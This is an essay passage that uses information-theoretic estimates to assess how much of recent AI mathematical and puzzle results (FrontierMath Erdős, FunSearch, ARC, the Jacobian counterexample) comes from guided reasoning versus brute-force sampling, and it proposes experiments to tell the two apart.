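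Formal proofs don't have this problem, because a random string is practically never a valid proof. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test with 68 conjectures from the mathematician Paul Erdős's collected problems, all open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean. With one attempt per conjecture and a budget of $300 for each, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, and four other models solved none. The researchers then gave Astra more attempts, many with larger budgets. The table covers 61 of the conjectures, each of which Astra attempted at least twice.

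| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | none |

Astra's success depended far more on the problem than on luck. It succeeded in 14 of these 192 attempts, or about 7%. If every attempt had that same chance, the probability of solving problem 74 six times out of six would be about one in seven million. Repeated attempts mattered mainly for the three problems that Astra solved only some of the time, and even at a success rate of one in three, the search contributes less than two bits of information.

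However, this counts only the search across attempts, and each attempt also contained a long search. The most expensive success took 84 hours, and the published figures don't include how many approaches the model tried in that time.

The repeated successes also show that some of these problems have several quite different solutions. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom judged after a quick examination that the six disproofs of problem 74 contained three distinct arguments, as did the four proofs of problem 126.

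### Evolving programs with a language model

Independent sampling doesn't use the results of earlier samples, so it resembles trying lock settings at random and forgetting which ones have failed. Code evolution can do better if partial success raises the score, as it does on the lock with a display.

In 2023 Google DeepMind used this method in a system called FunSearch. One problem was to choose as many points as possible from an eight-dimensional grid, with three positions along each dimension, so that no three were in a line. FunSearch evolved a short program that builds a set of 512 points. The largest set known before had 496. The search used on the order of a million samples from the language model.

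DeepMind's later system, AlphaEvolve, uses stronger language models than FunSearch and can evolve much longer programs. Its developers reported in 2025 that thousands of samples were enough, where FunSearch had used millions. A thousandfold reduction means that the model supplies about ten bits that previously came from the search, though the two systems didn't work on exactly the same problems.

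The developers also tested how much selection contributed by running a version of AlphaEvolve that always gave the language model the original program to improve, instead of the best ones so far. This version did considerably worse, so the full system relied on keeping partial successes and building on them, as natural selection does, as well as on the language model.

### The price of an ARC answer

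ARC is a series of puzzles that Chollet designed to test how well a system handles unfamiliar tasks. Each puzzle in the first two versions shows a few pairs of colored grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. ARC Prize plots each system's score against its cost on the *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* because it considers solving problems "efficiently with minimal resources" part of true intelligence.

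Guessing the answer grid in an ARC puzzle is hopeless, because a 10-by-10 grid in ten colors has 10^100 possible fillings, but guessing the rule that produces it can work. In 2020 the winner of the first ARC contest wrote a program that tried combinations of 142 hand-written grid operations and kept those that fit the examples. It solved about a fifth of the hidden puzzles. All the entries together solved about half, and most of them searched in similar ways. A good score on the first version of ARC was therefore weak evidence that a program wasn't using brute force, although people had supplied the operations.

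Language models can write the candidate rules themselves. *OpenClaw leads official ARC-AGI-3 community leaderboard* includes two systems from 2024 that did this. Ryan Greenblatt had a model write and refine thousands of programs per puzzle, and scored 43.0% for $40,000. Six months later, Jeremy Berman ran a genetic algorithm on programs written by a language model, and scored 53.6% for $2,900. Berman also used a newer model, so we can't credit the whole improvement to the genetic algorithm.

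In December 2024 OpenAI's reasoning model o3 solved 82.8% of 400 public puzzles for $6,677. With about 172 times as much computing, it solved 91.5%. If the cost rose in proportion, the second run cost about $1.15 million, and the 35 additional puzzles it solved cost about $33,000 each, compared with about $20 each for the first 331. Each doubling of the computing added only about 1.2 percentage points on average.

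By mid-2026 the price had fallen sharply. ARC Prize posts reproduced in *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* report that Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 92.0% on the first version for $1.04 per puzzle. o3's 91.5% cost roughly $2,900 per puzzle at the same rate, though the comparison is only approximate because Opus 4.8 was tested on an unpublished set of puzzles. Opus 4.8 also scored 72.1% on the harder ARC-AGI-2, for $2.74 per puzzle. ARC Prize's *Results* lists a score of 95.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 in November 2026, without a cost.

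### Counting actions in ARC-AGI-3

The newest version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of games without instructions, so a player has to find out what the controls do and what the goal is. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the test measures efficiency by counting actions (moves in the game). About 500 members of the public tried the games, and the baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it.

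GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than this baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI in the number of actions they use. It says that brute-force approaches still need far more actions than people do, but that frontier models are about as efficient as people once they have figured out how a game works.

The table shows Astra's score and total cost at four levels of reasoning effort. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. OpenAI's setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations.

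| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | OpenAI's setup |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

In both setups, the total cost was lowest at maximum effort, probably because thinking more about each move saved many moves. With o3, by contrast, a higher score took 172 times the computing. On games that Astra solved in both setups, it used 49% fewer tokens in OpenAI's setup than in the standard one, so some of the tokens in the standard setup were spent working out the same things again.

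Prices are even harder to compare between models and people. ARC Prize paid its human players about $12.78 per game attempted, plus a bonus for each game completed. It estimates that the electricity to run a brain for one attempt would cost 0.067 cents. The human price is therefore about 19,000 times higher if we count wages instead of energy.

Counting actions avoids that problem, but it leaves out any search between actions. In another setup, where Astra could run code, it wrote a maze solver for one game and added programs to deal with guards and patrols. Such a program could try every route through its own copy of the maze, and only the moves on the chosen route would count. But Astra would first have to work out the game's rules from a small number of moves. The action count therefore penalizes wasted experience, as Chollet's definition does, but it doesn't penalize wasted computing.

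### The Jacobian counterexample

The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, concerns maps that use polynomials to turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches or shrinks volumes near each point. If the determinant isn't zero at a point, the map can be reversed near that point. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map reverses the whole map.

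On July 19, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample found with the company's model Claude Fable 5. In three variables, its components are

F₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

F₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

F₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere. But the map has no inverse, because it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0).

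Tao (2026) notes in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force. The map has degree seven, so its Jacobian determinant could have terms of degree up to 18. About 1,300 coefficients must all be zero, whereas a general polynomial of degree seven in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust.

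A blind search would be hopeless, as a rough calculation shows. The map's three components have 360 coefficients in total. If each can be any whole number from −12 to 12, there are about 10^503 possible maps, and singling out one of them takes 1,672 bits. Even if the searcher knew that only 16 coefficients were nonzero, as in Alpöge's map, there would still be about 3 × 10^49 maps to try.

Those figures assume that only one map is acceptable, but there are many. Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, mentions that another mathematician found an infinite family of counterexamples within a day, and constructs more in every dimension above two. Nobody has counted how many of the 10^503 maps are counterexamples, so 1,672 bits is an upper limit.

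The problem also has a lot of structure that a searcher can use. Van den Essen, who has worked on the conjecture since 1985, derives essentially the same map by hand in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026). F₃ is the product of x and 2 − 3xy − x²z, and a component of a reversible map can't factor like this. He therefore starts from a similar product, x(1 + xy + x²z), and gives the other two components the simplest form he can, with z appearing only to the first power. The determinant then has a part with z², a part with z and a part without z. He makes the first two vanish by choosing the simplest polynomials that work. This leaves three unknown numbers, and making the last part constant gives their values as −2/3, −2/3 and −2/9.

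Brute force would also work at that stage. There are 127 fractions whose numerator and denominator are no larger than 10, counting zero and negative fractions, so there are about two million ways to choose three of them, and a computer could try them all quickly. Once reasoning has cut a search from 1,672 bits to 21, it hardly matters whether the searcher finishes by algebra or by trying every combination.

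This doesn't show how Fable found the map, because van den Essen already knew the answer and many other simple choices would have led nowhere. *How to Get a Fable CoT for the Jacobian Conjecture Refutation*, by the forum user SonOfLilit, also starts from the answer. SonOfLilit had one copy of Fable turn the known solution into hints, such as looking for a map that sends three points to one, and refined the hints until a fresh copy could find the counterexample. That suggests which ideas are enough to find it, but not how Fable originally did.

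### How much did the companies sample?

No published account gives the number of attempts behind the Jacobian result. People also contributed to it. *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Alpöge credits Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago with suggesting the problem. Mathew complained that one could check the counterexample but couldn't yet "tell a story" about it.

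Anthropic has been more open about a result from August. *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how a staff member who isn't a mathematician asked a research version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, then unsolved. The hypothesis is that certain zeros of a function connected with the prime numbers all lie on one line. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. After some encouragement, it coordinated about 60 agents for a day and a half. They didn't prove the hypothesis, but they did show that at least 67.2% of these zeros lie on the line, up from 41.6%. The two sessions used 31 million output tokens.

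Of the 60 agents, two developed the main ideas, 13 contributed to them and 30 tried to find new ideas but failed. Most of the others checked the arguments. If we treat the failed ideas and the agents looking for ideas as about 700 independent attempts with one success, the search supplied between nine and ten bits. This estimate is crude because the agents shared their work and each could try many things. The proof also combines results that human mathematicians had already published. According to a footnote, similar encouragement helped with the Jacobian conjecture, but the footnote doesn't include the number of attempts.

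OpenAI used far more computing in September to show that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that about 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours, at an estimated cost of several million dollars. Even 10,000 independent attempts would account for only 13 bits, and these weren't independent, because the agents exchanged almost five million messages. OpenAI also relied heavily on a strategy that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed over several years, so much of the credit belongs to them rather than to the model or the search.

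At the other extreme, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of the tokens needed to find ten results at roughly $2,000. But eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* reports that the company also tried other major problems without success and hasn't said how many. Adamczewski and Bloom quote Tao's complaint that successes are announced but failures aren't.

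In the researchers' own test, Astra's successful attempts cost between $47 and $1,384 each. But including failed attempts, the researchers spent over $220,000 to solve five problems, or about $44,000 per problem.

### Telling guided search from blind search

We can't tell from the cost of a search whether it was blind. A guided search can cost millions of dollars if its target is very difficult to find, and a blind search can cost almost nothing if the space is small.

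Researchers could get better evidence by taking away the guidance. Removing a lock's display slows the tester but not the motor. Likewise, researchers could give a code-evolution system random scores while it searches, and use the true scores only to recognize a solution at the end. If the system found solutions just as quickly, it wasn't using the scores. They could also replace one long run with many short, independent runs that use the same amount of computing in total. If the long run succeeded much more often, the model was probably learning from its failures.

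Researchers could also test for blind search by giving a model problems that share a pattern but differ in size, and measuring how many samples each takes. Each added bit doubles the length of a blind search, so a 40-bit problem would take about a million times as many samples as a 20-bit one. A model that needs that many more probably isn't using the pattern, while one that needs about the same number for both is. Exponential growth alone wouldn't prove that the search was blind, though, because some problems may have no efficient method.

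Running the search again would give the most direct evidence about a single discovery. Fable 5 came out before the Jacobian counterexample, so its training text can't have included the answer. Anthropic could run it many times with the original prompt and no internet access, and publish every attempt. If it found a counterexample in one run out of 50, repeated runs would account for less than six bits. Transcripts would show how it searched within each run. Deriving conditions on the coefficients, as van den Essen did, would be strong evidence of guidance, while using a program to test billions of arbitrary coefficients would point to brute force.
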